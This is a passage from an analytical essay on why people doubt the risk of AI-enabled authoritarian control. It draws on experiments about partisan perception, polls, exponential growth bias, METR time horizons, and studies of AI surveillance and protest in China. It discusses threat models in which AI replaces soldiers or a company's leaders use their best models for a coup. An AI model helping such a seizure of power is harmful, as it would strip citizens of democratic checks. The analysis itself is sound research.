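where *x* is the voter's favourite policy, *y* is the candidate's policy, and *a* is how much the voter cares about the issue. *M* is 1 if the candidate is undemocratic and 0 if not, and *d* is how much the voter cares about democracy.

Suppose *a* is 8 and *d* is 2. Policies lie on a line with the centre at 0. An undemocratic candidate stands at 0.2 and a democratic rival at −0.2. Ruth's favourite policy is 0.2, the same as the undemocratic candidate's, so her payoff from him is −2, all of it from his attack on democracy. Her payoff from the rival is −8 × 0.4² = −1.28, so she votes for the rival. Her brother cares just as much about democracy, but his favourite policy is 0.4. That is so far from the rival's position that his payoff is lower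 from the rival (−2.88) than from the undemocratic candidate (−2.32), so he votes for the undemocratic candidate.

This is why the model predicts that polarisation weakens the public as a check on politicians, and the experiment supported this. Voters who saw little difference between the candidates' policies punished undemocratic behaviour at four times the rate of those who strongly preferred one candidate.

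Choosing between invented candidates has no consequences for a respondent, but Graham and Svolik also found a real case. On the eve of a 2017 special election in Montana, one of the main candidates assaulted a journalist. Most of the state's registered voters had already cast absentee ballots, so the researchers could compare them with people who voted on election day. Voters punished the candidate by crossing party lines only in politically moderate precincts.

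None of this is quite evidence of disbelief. The same respondents had rated a list of political practices one to three weeks before the experiment, and the vast majority correctly identified the undemocratic ones. So Ruth's brother may know what he is voting for. If so, he would be no help in a crisis, but it would be wrong to say he finds the danger implausible.

### When a liked policy makes an act look democratic

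Krishnarajan (2023), in *Rationalizing Democracy*, argues that many such voters don't know what they are voting for, because they change their view of what counts as democratic. In October and November 2020, he asked about 3,300 Americans to read four short descriptions of something a senator had done or proposed, and to rate whether each made the country more or less democratic. In one version, the senator proposed letting in more immigrants. In another, the senator also proposed banning public protests by vocal anti-immigration activists. Other respondents read about a senator who proposed letting in fewer immigrants and banning protests by pro-immigration activists.

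| Who answered | Called a left-wing undemocratic act highly undemocratic | Called a right-wing undemocratic act highly undemocratic |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing respondents | 36% | 62% |
| Right-wing respondents | 51% | 27% |

The acts were equivalent apart from the politics, yet each side was about 25 percentage points less likely to condemn its own. On the five-point scale, the most left-wing and most right-wing respondents rated the two kinds of act 0.5 to 0.6 points apart, about 15% of the largest possible difference. An estimated 66% of all respondents rated an undemocratic act they agreed with as at least as democratic as an ordinary act they disagreed with.

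People also made the opposite mistake. When a left-wing senator did something normal, such as hosting a dinner for a pro-immigration group, 48% of right-wing respondents thought it made the country "much less democratic", as did 46% of left-wing respondents judging normal right-wing behaviour. So partisanship leads people to see threats in harmless acts as well as to overlook real ones, and both errors may affect polls that find widespread fear for democracy.

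Respondents might call an act democratic merely to show that they like it. To guard against this, Krishnarajan asked people whether they approved of the senator's behaviour before asking about democracy, so that they could express their feelings first. He also had them choose in advance the feature of democracy they valued most, such as free elections, and then asked how the act affected that feature. The bias remained, which weakens the objection, though some people may still have answered out of loyalty to their side.

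He repeated the main parts of the experiment with more than 28,000 people in 22 democracies and found the same pattern in most of them. The exceptions included Israel and Taiwan. The pattern was more common in democracies that had recently backslid than in old, well-functioning ones. That could mean people in healthy democracies judge more fairly, or that leaders find it easier to erode a democracy where people already judge less fairly.

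A difference in design helps reconcile the two experiments. Graham and Svolik asked people to rate each practice on its own, with no candidate to choose, while Krishnarajan attached each practice to a policy that people liked or disliked. Many people can probably recognise an undemocratic act on a list but not when it comes with something they want. A newer American study also found that views about bending democratic norms often depend on which party would gain (Petrova, 2026, *Both Democrats and Republicans justify undemocratic actions that help their party*).

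Neither experiment mentioned AI, but governments usually introduce surveillance alongside a policy. Hungary's parliament allowed facial recognition as part of a ban on a Pride march. A Hungarian who disliked the march could have seen the cameras as a way to enforce a good law, but might have been appalled if a different government had used them on a march against immigration. Partisan perception explains disbelief in the risk of gradual erosion better than general optimism does. It explains much less of the disbelief in a secret coup, which would not come with a popular policy.

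### Do Americans think their own democracy is safe?

Most people don't expect their own country to be spared. In a summer 2025 poll, 76% of American adults saw a serious threat to the future of democracy, including 89% of Democrats, 80% of independents and 57% of Republicans (The Hill's *Three in four say democracy facing serious threat*). In late January 2026, more than seven in ten still thought democracy was in jeopardy (Marist Poll's *The State of the Union, February 2026* (2026)). In February, about two-thirds said the system of checks and balances was not working well, twice the share in December 2024, the month before Donald Trump returned to office (PBS News' *Checks and balances aren't working under Trump, growing majority says* (2026)).

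Some survey questions came close to naming authoritarian rule. In PRRI's *Darkening Mood and Shifting Political Loyalties Ahead of Midterm Elections* (2026), respondents chose between two statements about Trump. 58% agreed that he was a "potentially dangerous dictator" whose power should be limited, and 37% that he was a strong leader who should have the power he needs. 90% of Democrats and 64% of independents chose the first statement, while 77% of Republicans chose the second. The survey offered no moderate option, and the word "potentially" makes the first statement weaker. Still, most Americans were willing to apply the word "dictator" to their own president, so they are unlikely to think dictatorship is possible only abroad.

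Supporters of each US party have rated American democracy higher when their own party held the White House, according to Bright Line Watch, which has asked the public to score it from 0 to 100 since 2017. The gap between the parties reached a record 18 points in early 2026, with Republicans at 64 and Democrats at 45. By July it had narrowed to about eight (Bright Line Watch).

Confidence in elections shows the same reversal. Pew Research Center's *How confident are Americans in the midterm elections’ fairness and accuracy?* (2026) reports these shares of people who were very or somewhat confident that the next election would be fair and accurate. The figures for each party include people who lean towards it.

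| President at the time | Date | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | April 2020 | 75% | 46% |
| Biden | August 2022 | 46% | 81% |
| Biden | July 2024 | 47% | 77% |
| Trump | July 2026 | 55% | 58% |

The 2026 row is an exception, because Republicans were no more confident than Democrats even though their party held the presidency. The president's repeated claims of widespread fraud may have lowered their confidence. Only 25% of Republicans told Bright Line Watch in July that elections were free of pervasive fraud or manipulation, down from 50% in February 2025. The prospect of losing Congress may also have lowered their confidence.

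So Republicans and Democrats can both fear for democracy but mean different things by it. In a Gallup poll reported in Semafor's *Midterm election fears run high, poll finds* (2026), 78% of Republicans worried about ineligible people voting, compared with 36% of Democrats. The parties were closer on whether politicians would pressure election officials to change results, which worried nearly seven in ten adults, including 56% of Republicans. The 76% who saw a serious threat to democracy may also have had political violence in mind, since nearly three-quarters called it a major problem in the same poll (Michigan Public's *Most feel democracy is threatened and political violence is a major problem* (2025)).

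People are more optimistic when they look further ahead. In July 2026 Bright Line Watch asked which of four descriptions fit the American political system then and which would fit it in 2032. Only 16% of the public thought the country had free and fair elections with strong checks on those in power, but 38% thought this was the most likely description for 2032. Among political scientists the share rose from 3% to 17%, so the public was about twice as likely to expect this outcome.

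This optimism could be wishful thinking or a partisan forecast. In the survey from early 2026, Democrats expected their rating of democracy to rise by 12 points by 2032, while Republicans expected almost no change. Many Democrats presumably assumed that Trump would be gone and their party back in power.

A minority expected no recovery. Fourteen percent of the public thought that those in power already couldn't be voted out and faced no real checks, and the same share thought this was the most likely description for 2032. The political scientists gave that outcome an average probability of 8%. This is about the closest these surveys come to estimating the probability of entrenched rule in a major democracy, but the question didn't cover AI or how long such rule would last. Bright Line Watch notes that its experts have tended to be too pessimistic.

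### Denial and resignation

Someone who does nothing about a danger may not believe in it, or may believe in it but think nothing would help. If Ruth ignores a petition against facial recognition, she may think her government would never misuse the cameras, or that it will misuse them whatever she signs. Asking her how likely misuse is would show which she believes, since she would give a low figure in the first case and a high one in the second.

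*Risk Denial in the Age of AI* (Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson, 2026) looked for denial but found mostly resignation. The researchers interviewed 13 people, chosen for convenience from fields such as finance, technology and public administration. Each participant read one invented story about AI going wrong, involving a discriminatory algorithm, a leak of personal data or a blackout. The participants knew about many of the risks, including manipulation and the loss of privacy, but saw no realistic alternative and no way to influence what happened, and one asked, "Why expend the effort?"

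The participants also answered the same eight-item questionnaire before the story, after it, and again after a related newspaper headline. On a scale from 1 to 10, average agreement that AI poses significant risks to privacy rose from 7.92 to 8.75 and then 8.83. Support for stricter regulation rose from 8.25 to 9.42, then fell slightly to 9.33. Both averages were already high before the story, which also suggests that these people weren't in denial.

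Meier and colleagues stress that the study is exploratory. With thirteen hand-picked participants, it can't show how common resignation is. It had no control group, and people who answer the same questions three times in one sitting can often guess how their answers are expected to change. Every story was negative, and none involved authoritarian rule. The study is useful mainly because it shows that researchers could be wrong to infer disbelief from inaction.

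People can believe a danger is real without resigning themselves to it. Swenson and Sanders (2026), in *Democrats’ faith in election results is falling but still exceeds Republicans’*, quote Daemien Williams, an Illinois Democrat who worries that Trump and other Republicans will intimidate voters or seize ballots. He says his trust is at an all-time low, but he still plans to vote because it is the only power he has. Resignation may be more of a problem with AI than with elections, since most people know how to vote but few know how to influence an AI company or a police database.

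### Does trust explain disbelief?

If people doubt the risk because they trust their institutions, those with little trust should rate it higher. The best test would be to ask the same people how much they trust the government, the courts and the police, and how likely they think AI-enabled authoritarian control is in their own country. None of the surveys covered here included both questions.

Some indirect evidence supports the explanation. About four in ten Black Americans said in April 2026 that the right to vote faced a major threat, the highest share of any racial group, according to The New Indian Express' *Most Americans see freedoms under threat but core to nation's identity*. American governments denied many of their parents and grandparents the vote, so they have good reason to trust government less. In the dispute over Anthropic, Republicans were also more willing than other voters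 to side with the government, which their own party ran.

The Clearer Thinking study is evidence against the idea that trust in the people in power reduces worry about authoritarian control. Republicans at the time rated American democracy far higher than Democrats did, so if trust reduced this worry, conservatives should have been noticeably less worried than liberals. The study found no notable link between conservatism and worry. But a study of that size could have missed a weak link, and conservatives who read about "regimes" could have been thinking of China or of the next Democratic president.

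That last possibility may explain the conflict. Party loyalty seems to matter much more when a question is about the current government than when it describes a danger any government could pose. If so, trust affects whom people suspect more than whether they find the danger believable.

Changes over time could help separate these possibilities. Democrats' confidence in fair elections fell by 19 points between 2024 and 2026, while Republicans' rose by eight. If trust drives disbelief, AI-enabled authoritarian control should have come to seem more likely to Democrats over those two years and less likely to Republicans. But none of these pollsters asked the same question about such control in both years.

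## How does rapid technological change affect the judgement?

Ruth, the schoolteacher, put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 20 years at 5%. AI can't do the work of an army today, so her answer depends partly on how fast she expects it to improve, and she may expect too little. She may also have missed change that has already happened, such as new software in the cameras on her way to work. A person can make either error without the other. Underestimating future progress makes a coup or permanent rule hard to believe, while overlooking past change is more likely to distort judgements about surveillance and democratic backsliding.

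### Exponential growth bias

People tend to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias. In a 1975 experiment by Wagenaar and Sagaria, participants saw a series of figures that rose faster and faster, then predicted a later one. Ninety percent of them gave less than half the correct value.

Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, describe the error with a simple model. If a series multiplies by *g* at each step, people continue it as if it multiplied by

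*α* × *g*ᵝ

where *α* is 1 or slightly more and *β* is usually below 0.2. So people use the right method, multiplying by the same number each time, but their number is far too small. Take the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, in which *g* is about 2.72. Five steps later it reaches about 22,000. Someone with an *α* of 1 and a *β* of 0.2 would multiply by only 1.22 at each step and answer about 400.

More information can make people underestimate growth even more. Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students three, five or seven points from the same growth curves. Students who saw seven points gave predictions about a third as high as those who saw three. This is probably because people judge growth from the gaps between neighbouring figures, and the gaps are smaller when there are more points on the same curve. If this applies to AI, someone who reads about every new model may expect less progress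 than someone who checks once a year. But the students who saw fewer points were just more willing to write down a large number, and were no more sensitive to the rate of growth.

During the pandemic, psychologists could test people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth on something they cared about. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans in March 2020 to guess the number of cases on each of the previous five days. The average guesses formed almost a straight line, too high at the start and too low at the end, and underestimated the growth by 45.7%. In a later experiment, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) found that people extended straight trends accurately but underestimated noisy exponential ones, so their difficulty was specific to the exponential curve.

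The bias depends on how growth is presented. In Schonger and Sele's *Intuition and exponential growth*, 65% of participants showed the bias when they read that a disease was growing by 9% a day, but only 41% did when they read that cases doubled every eight days. With faster growth, the shares were 90% and 67%, so the doubling times that AI researchers often quote reduce the bias but don't remove it. Charts can mislead in either direction. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, participants underestimated future growth on an ordinary scale and overestimated it on a logarithmic one, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity.

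None of these experiments was about AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI "may be another example" of people expecting straight-line change, but does not test this. Researchers could test it properly by showing people a record of AI progress that omits the last two years, asking them to predict those years, and comparing the predictions with what happened.

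### From one hour to sixty-four

Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and the length of the tasks it can do doubles every four months. It will reach 2 hours after four months, 8 after a year and 64 after two years, which is more than a week and a half of full-time work. A person who sees only the first doubling and assumes growth in a straight line will add one hour every four months. She will expect 4 hours after a year and 7 after two.

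The example resembles the best-known measurement of AI progress, by the non-profit organisation METR. METR estimates an AI system's "50% time horizon", which is how long people take to do the software tasks that the system completes half the time. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the horizon's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizons of two versions of the older model GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. The table applies both doubling times to a system that starts with a one-hour horizon.

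| Assumption | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the first doubling | 4 hours | 7 hours |
| Doubling every 165 days | 4.6 hours | 21 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 6.9 hours | 48 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 8 hours | 64 hours |

After one year the straight line is barely below the 165-day curve, so an observer who assumes linear growth could see nothing wrong. By the end of the second year, her estimate is too low by a factor of three. The revision from 165 days to 131 more than doubles the two-year figure, though it sounds minor. People seem to be especially bad at such comparisons. When Schonger and Sele asked what difference a slower growth rate would make to an epidemic, at least 87% of participants showed the bias in either format.

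### What the horizons leave out

METR's numbers are less exact than the smooth curves in the table suggest. METR estimates a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. At an 80% success rate, the same model's horizon is only about 70 minutes. An official who wanted AI to run a police operation would presumably care more about the 70-minute figure, and might want a success rate well above 80%.

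METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With a doubling time of four months, a shift that large would change the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about five months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the doubling time too.

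Some doublings of an AI system's time horizon are also harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

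Other curves can also fit the same points. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data in February and found that growth had already passed its fastest point. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a rival forecast. METR's November update counts against an early slowdown, at least for some skills. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

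The same update reported much weaker results on work that requires judgement. METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train AI more easily when a computer can check the answer, as it can in coding and mathematics. Matching a face to a name can be checked in this way, but deciding which general will stay loyal can't. Rapid progress on checkable tasks might therefore help surveillance more than it helps anyone planning a coup.

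Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart implies, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, Ruth could correctly expect slower progress than the METR trend, whether or not she understands exponential growth.

### What people expect

Experts have often underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2021 they greatly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, two sets of test questions for AI, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). In a later forecasting contest, AI experts underestimated progress even more than the other forecasters did. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent results suggest its median expert still expects too little progress.

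These mistakes aren't clear evidence of exponential growth bias. A test score can't go above 100%, so it can't grow exponentially for long, and a forecaster might have failed to foresee a new training method. Experts also work from incomplete information. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes an 11-week METR investigation inside Anthropic, where staff had three models better than any the public had seen. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.) METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

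Some specialists had expected a smaller speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The top of his range is the bottom of METR's, so he may have been only slightly wrong. Ruth is in a worse position than he was, because she judges AI by the products she can use.

Most people expect AI to keep advancing. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the American public. In every group, the median respondent expected substantial advances by 2030. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to "moderate" or "rapid" progress. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five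 days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

An economist could accept METR's trend in full and still doubt that the moderate scenario will happen by 2030. Five days is about 40 hours of work. If the 50% horizon doubled every four months, starting from Claude Opus 4.6, it would pass 40 hours in about seven months, in September 2026. The 80% horizon, if it doubled at the same rate, would get there in late 2027. Both dates are well before 2030, but the moderate scenario requires success on nearly every job, as cheaply and reliably as a person would do it, and it also includes robots and laboratory science.

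The public's feelings about the pace of AI development are clearer than its forecasts. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, reported by the Associated Press and carried by Boston 25 News, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans, and people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60.

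People who answer "too fast" are expressing what they want, though, and this reveals little about what they predict. A person who expects AI to handle 7-hour tasks in two years may already find that alarming, and would presumably find 64-hour tasks more so. So the poll doesn't show that the public is free of exponential growth bias, but it does make it harder to argue that people dismiss the risks of AI because they think nothing much is happening.

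### Change that has already happened

People react less to something the longer they live with it, which psychologists call habituation. Their idea of what is normal can also change. The Daily Climate's *New study finds simple visuals can cut through climate change apathy* calls it "shifting baselines" when people come to treat gradual environmental change as normal.

Suppose the number of cameras in Ruth's city grows by 10% every year. Each year's increase looks small, but after 20 years the city has 6.7 times as many cameras. To notice the change, Ruth would have to compare today's streets with those of 20 years ago, which few people have a reason to do. A colleague who moved there last year has only known the city with about as many cameras as it has now.

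Rachit Dubey and his colleagues used climate data to study why gradual change makes so little impression. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), 799 Americans read about an invented town with cold winters. Some saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and others saw a graph that showed only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers matched the graphs in pairs so that the trend was equally strong in both.

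People who saw the lake graph rated the town as more affected by climate change than people who saw the temperatures did (7.5 out of 10 compared with 6.6). They even thought the temperature had changed more. The difference in ratings appeared again with records from five real lakes (7.8 compared with 6.7).

A second experiment looked at the reason. The researchers asked 398 people whether they could see a point where the pattern clearly changed. In the lake group 73% said yes, compared with 56% in the temperature group, although the data contained no such point. People who thought they saw a sudden shift also rated the impact higher. Liu and colleagues found the same tendency in a statistical model that searched for the year of a change, using the rule

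P(change in year *i* | data) ∝ P(data | change in year *i*) × P(change in year *i*)

The model could treat a slightly warm year in the temperature data as ordinary variation, but a lake either freezes or doesn't, so a run of unfrozen years looked more like a break with the past. The two-state graph made people notice a real trend partly by giving the false impression that it had happened suddenly. Emotion also played some part. When the trend was unclear, the words "froze" and "did not freeze" had more effect than labels giving the temperature as above or below 29°F.

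### Do the climate results apply to surveillance?

The number of cameras in a city changes gradually, like the temperature in the graph, whereas police either may or may not use facial recognition for a petty offence, which makes that question more like the lake. Hungary's answer changed from no to yes in 2025. This was a real break, so describing it in two states wouldn't create the illusion of one. Democratic backsliding is more like the temperature because it has no single decisive day.

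The experiments have several limitations. Participants looked at 80 years of data in one sitting, whereas people live through surveillance a year at a time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test how people adapt over time, so their experiments explain why a graph of gradual change looks undramatic, but not how habituation works. Participants also rated the impact of a change and were never asked how likely it was.

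Much of the change in surveillance is also invisible. A street camera looks the same after the police connect it to face-recognition software. If Ruth doesn't react, she may not know about the software. Telling her would probably help in that case, but it would help less if she is habituated, because she would already know and have stopped caring.

That difference matters for the claim that people find authoritarian control implausible, because habituation, if it is at work, should lower perceived severity and concern more than perceived likelihood. Someone who has got used to cameras is more likely to think they don't matter than to doubt that they exist. The German public's milder view of surveillance fits this pattern, though a single survey can't show that people had become more relaxed over time.

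People's political views can also affect what they notice. Liu and colleagues cite a survey in which many Floridians could not detect five years of rising temperatures, and respondents' sense of the risk was more closely related to their beliefs and party than to the weather. Krishnarajan found a similar partisan bias in how people judge undemocratic acts.

### Does faster AI mean faster political change?

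During the pandemic, correcting exponential growth bias changed people's political opinions. When Lammers and colleagues had Americans estimate future infections in five short steps instead of one jump, their estimates rose by 173% and their support for social distancing increased. These results are not evidence that teaching people about AI's doubling time would make them take authoritarian control more seriously.

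More infections plainly mean more illness, but better AI would lead to a dictatorship only after several further steps. Suppose an AI-enabled coup is impossible without AI that can replace soldiers. If Ruth thinks such AI has a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and that a coup has a 50% chance if it does, her overall estimate for a coup is 5%. Learning about exponential growth might raise her estimate for the AI's arrival to 60%, and so her overall estimate to 30%. But if she already assumes the AI will arrive and still gives a coup only a 5% chance, learning about exponential growth wouldn't change her estimate.

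Economists provide an example of the second attitude. Most of those in Karger and colleagues' survey expected significant AI progress, but their forecasts for the economy stayed close to historical trends. Across the expert groups, disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do, and much less from different views of how soon it would arrive. The same may be true of politics. In the LEAP forecasts, some experts connected rapid AI progress with more authoritarian governments, but the published results don't show whether the public does. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican who spoke to the Associated Press, expects AI to keep progressing and said "the speed doesn't really bother me".

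People who doubt that AI will change society quickly may be right. Karger and colleagues note that even the most powerful technologies can take decades to change a whole economy, because regulation, social norms and practical difficulties slow their use. Governments face similar delays. An army has to buy new weapons, test them and train people to use them, and a better AI model doesn't automatically speed up these steps.

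The delays are shorter for some forms of authoritarian control than for others, however. Hungary's parliament needed only a vote to allow facial recognition, because the technology already existed. A coup from inside an AI company might also take less time than ordinary adoption, because the company could use its best models before anyone else had them. Even so, the chief executive in Forethought's story needs factories and a fleet of drones, and Ruth can't tell from the doubling time for software tasks how long those would take to build.

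## When is disbelief reasonable?

Ruth's 5% estimate for an AI-enabled coup could still be right even if she reached it through poor reasoning, perhaps because she couldn't picture the steps or expected AI to improve at a constant rate. Someone with none of the biases described so far could still doubt that AI will help rulers as much as people fear, and some of the reasons for doubt are good.

### Can software find the dissidents?

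The most ambitious claim for AI surveillance is that it will pick out opponents before they act. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that it can't do this reliably, however good the software becomes. A system that scores people for risk needs a threshold above which the police take notice. If officials set it low, they harass harmless people, who grow resentful, and if they set it high, they miss real opponents. The paper calls this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

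The dilemma is worse because active opponents are rare. In one of their examples, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. On average it catches 9.9 of the ten, but it also flags 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. The chance that a flagged person is a threat is then

9.9 / (9.9 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.001

or one in a thousand. Police who follow up every alert waste nearly all their time, and police who ignore the alerts have bought a system they don't use.

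People also adapt to surveillance by wearing masks, talking in code or leaving their phones at home, so a model trained on last year's dissidents relies on outdated signs. Officials distort the data too. Local officials may hide trouble when ordered to keep things stable, or exaggerate it when ordered to be vigilant.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's experience in the pandemic. A "Health Code" gave each person a colour, and a red code could confine someone to their home. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them travelling to a protest. That November, people protested against lockdowns in several cities, and on 7 December the government suddenly relaxed the rules. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such swings between strict and loose control "threshold whiplash".

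The Henan case supports their argument less well than the others. The officials knew who the depositors were, so they didn't have to guess who might cause trouble, and the codes reportedly kept the depositors from travelling. The affair damaged trust in the system, but it also showed how useful such a system can be against people officials have already identified.

Anastasopoulos and Lian use the "panopticon bluff" to explain why such fallible software seems so powerful. Jeremy Bentham designed a prison, the panopticon, in which one guard could see any inmate at any time. Inmates would behave because they never knew whether he was looking. A government that advertises its AI as all-seeing gets the same benefit, and people censor themselves far beyond its real ability to monitor them. But citizens who only pretend to be loyal also mislead their rulers, and once people have watched the cameras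 fail, their fear can turn to anger. On this account, exaggerating the power of the cameras helps the government, and citizens who doubt that power help to weaken it.

### What facial recognition did to protest in China

The arithmetic about rare opponents is correct, but Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they write that no amount of processing power can change it. If the system flagged 0.01% of harmless people instead of 1%, it would flag about 100 of them instead of 10,000. AI could also do much of the checking that now overwhelms human analysts, and some rulers would be willing to keep watch on 10,000 harmless people.

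The arithmetic matters much less when the police already have a face to look for. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin held a one-man demonstration in Moscow, and the metro's surveillance system identified him. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI does this kind of identification well. Their argument is mainly about predicting who will become an opponent, and a government can do a lot of harm without such predictions.

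*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best measurement of that harm. It combines news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with a database of nearly three million government contracts. Local police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest. This makes it hard to measure whether the technology works, because in a simple comparison the places with the most unrest would also have the most AI.

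Beraja and colleagues got round the problem with the weather. Protests are more likely in some conditions than in others, and police purchases don't affect the weather. A statistical procedure chose the conditions that best predicted local unrest from 18 weather variables, combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. The researchers then compared how much such weather raised unrest in places where the police had already bought different amounts of AI. In simplified form, their model is

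unrest = *b*₁ × AI + *b*₂ × weather + *b*₃ × (weather × AI) + other factors

where *b*₃ shows whether AI weakens the effect of the weather. They measured everything in standard deviations, a common unit for how much a quantity varies. In a place with an average amount of police AI, weather one unit more favourable to protest raised unrest by 0.92 units. In a place with one unit more AI, it raised unrest by only 0.69, about a quarter less. When police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the effect of the weather fell by at least half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference.

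The basic estimate narrowly missed the usual 5% standard of statistical significance, but met it once Beraja and colleagues allowed for local income, population and government revenue together. The police also chose which places got AI, so places with a lot of it may have differed in other ways. To check this, they looked at facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. It had no significant effect on unrest, which suggests that policing, rather than a general taste for technology, made the difference.

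Another of their results is relevant to the idea that AI could replace the people rulers depend on. A year after police forces bought facial recognition, they were hiring fewer officers and a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs, so the state still needed police but fewer of them on patrol.

None of this shows that AI keeps the Chinese government in power, and Beraja and colleagues say they don't claim it does. Three-quarters of the weather's effect on unrest remained. A fall in reported protests can't show whether people became less angry or just more careful.

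The two accounts are therefore compatible. Facial recognition can discourage many small local protests and still fail against a national one, as it did in China in late 2022, after the period that Beraja and colleagues studied. In Iran, street cameras used to detect women without the compulsory hijab did not stop women from defying the law, or millions of people from joining the uprising of January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived through extreme violence, helped by foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. This is good evidence that cameras are not enough to prevent mass defiance. But the regime relied on people who could in principle have refused to shoot, and a regime with armed robots wouldn't have to.

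### How often do democracies fall?

Coups in mature democracies are almost unknown, which is a strong reason to think the next one unlikely. It isn't a reason to think it impossible. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 mature democracies each went 60 years without a successful coup, which makes 1,800 country-years. If the true chance of a coup were *r* per year in each country, the chance of such a clean record would be

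(1 − *r*)¹⁸⁰⁰

This stays above 5% until *r* reaches about 0.17% a year, or 3.3% over 20 years. Even a perfect record would be consistent with a risk of that size, although the best guess from the record alone would be much lower. Ruth's 5% is higher than both, so she must already believe that the next 20 years could differ from the past.

Until now, a coup has needed many helpers. As long as that remains true, a sceptic can reasonably rely on the record of past coups, but that would change if AI took over the helpers' work.

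Most of the danger also comes from sources other than coups. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), from the V-Dem research institute at the University of Gothenburg, counts 44 countries that were becoming less democratic at the end of 2025 and 18 that were becoming more democratic. Of the 44, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those have since become autocracies. In Hungary, Serbia and Mexico, parties that had won elections led the decline.

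All 28 countries were already in decline, so 15 out of 28 is not a stable democracy's chance of collapse. The count leaves out countries that have started to recover, such as Poland and Brazil, and some where the decline ended in a settled autocracy, such as Turkey. Eight of the 13 that are still democracies joined the list only this year or last, so their outcome is unknown.

Military coups still matter outside the United States. Since 2000, V-Dem has recorded only six one-year declines in democracy larger than the American decline in 2025. Five followed military coups, in Burkina Faso, Fiji, Myanmar and, twice, Thailand. The sixth was in Tunisia, where the president seized extra powers. A low rate of success does not mean that attempts are rare. South Korea's president tried to impose martial law in 2024 and failed, and V-Dem still classes the country as a liberal democracy.

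The Economist Intelligence Unit, whose index the LEAP forecasters used, is more hopeful about the same year. EIU (2026) reports that democracy scores stabilised in 2025 after eight years of decline, and that the strongest democracies were remarkably stable. The average score rose from 5.17 to 5.19 out of 10, according to The Common Sense's *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025*. Democracy Without Borders reports that EIU now rates 80 countries as full or flawed democracies, three more than a year earlier, and 87 as hybrid or authoritarian, three fewer.

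V-Dem's and EIU's figures differ partly because they use different definitions. V-Dem puts 74% of the world's population in autocracies, which include countries whose multiparty elections aren't sufficiently free and fair. It counts India, with almost 1.5 billion people, as an autocracy. EIU uses "authoritarian" only for its lowest-scoring countries, which have 39.2% of the world's population, according to Food Logistics' *U.S. Democracy Deteriorates Following President Trump’s Inauguration*. V-Dem also focuses on the average person's experience, so declines in large countries count for more. Both institutes marked down the United States, which V-Dem no longer classifies as a liberal democracy and which fell from 28th to 34th in EIU's ranking.

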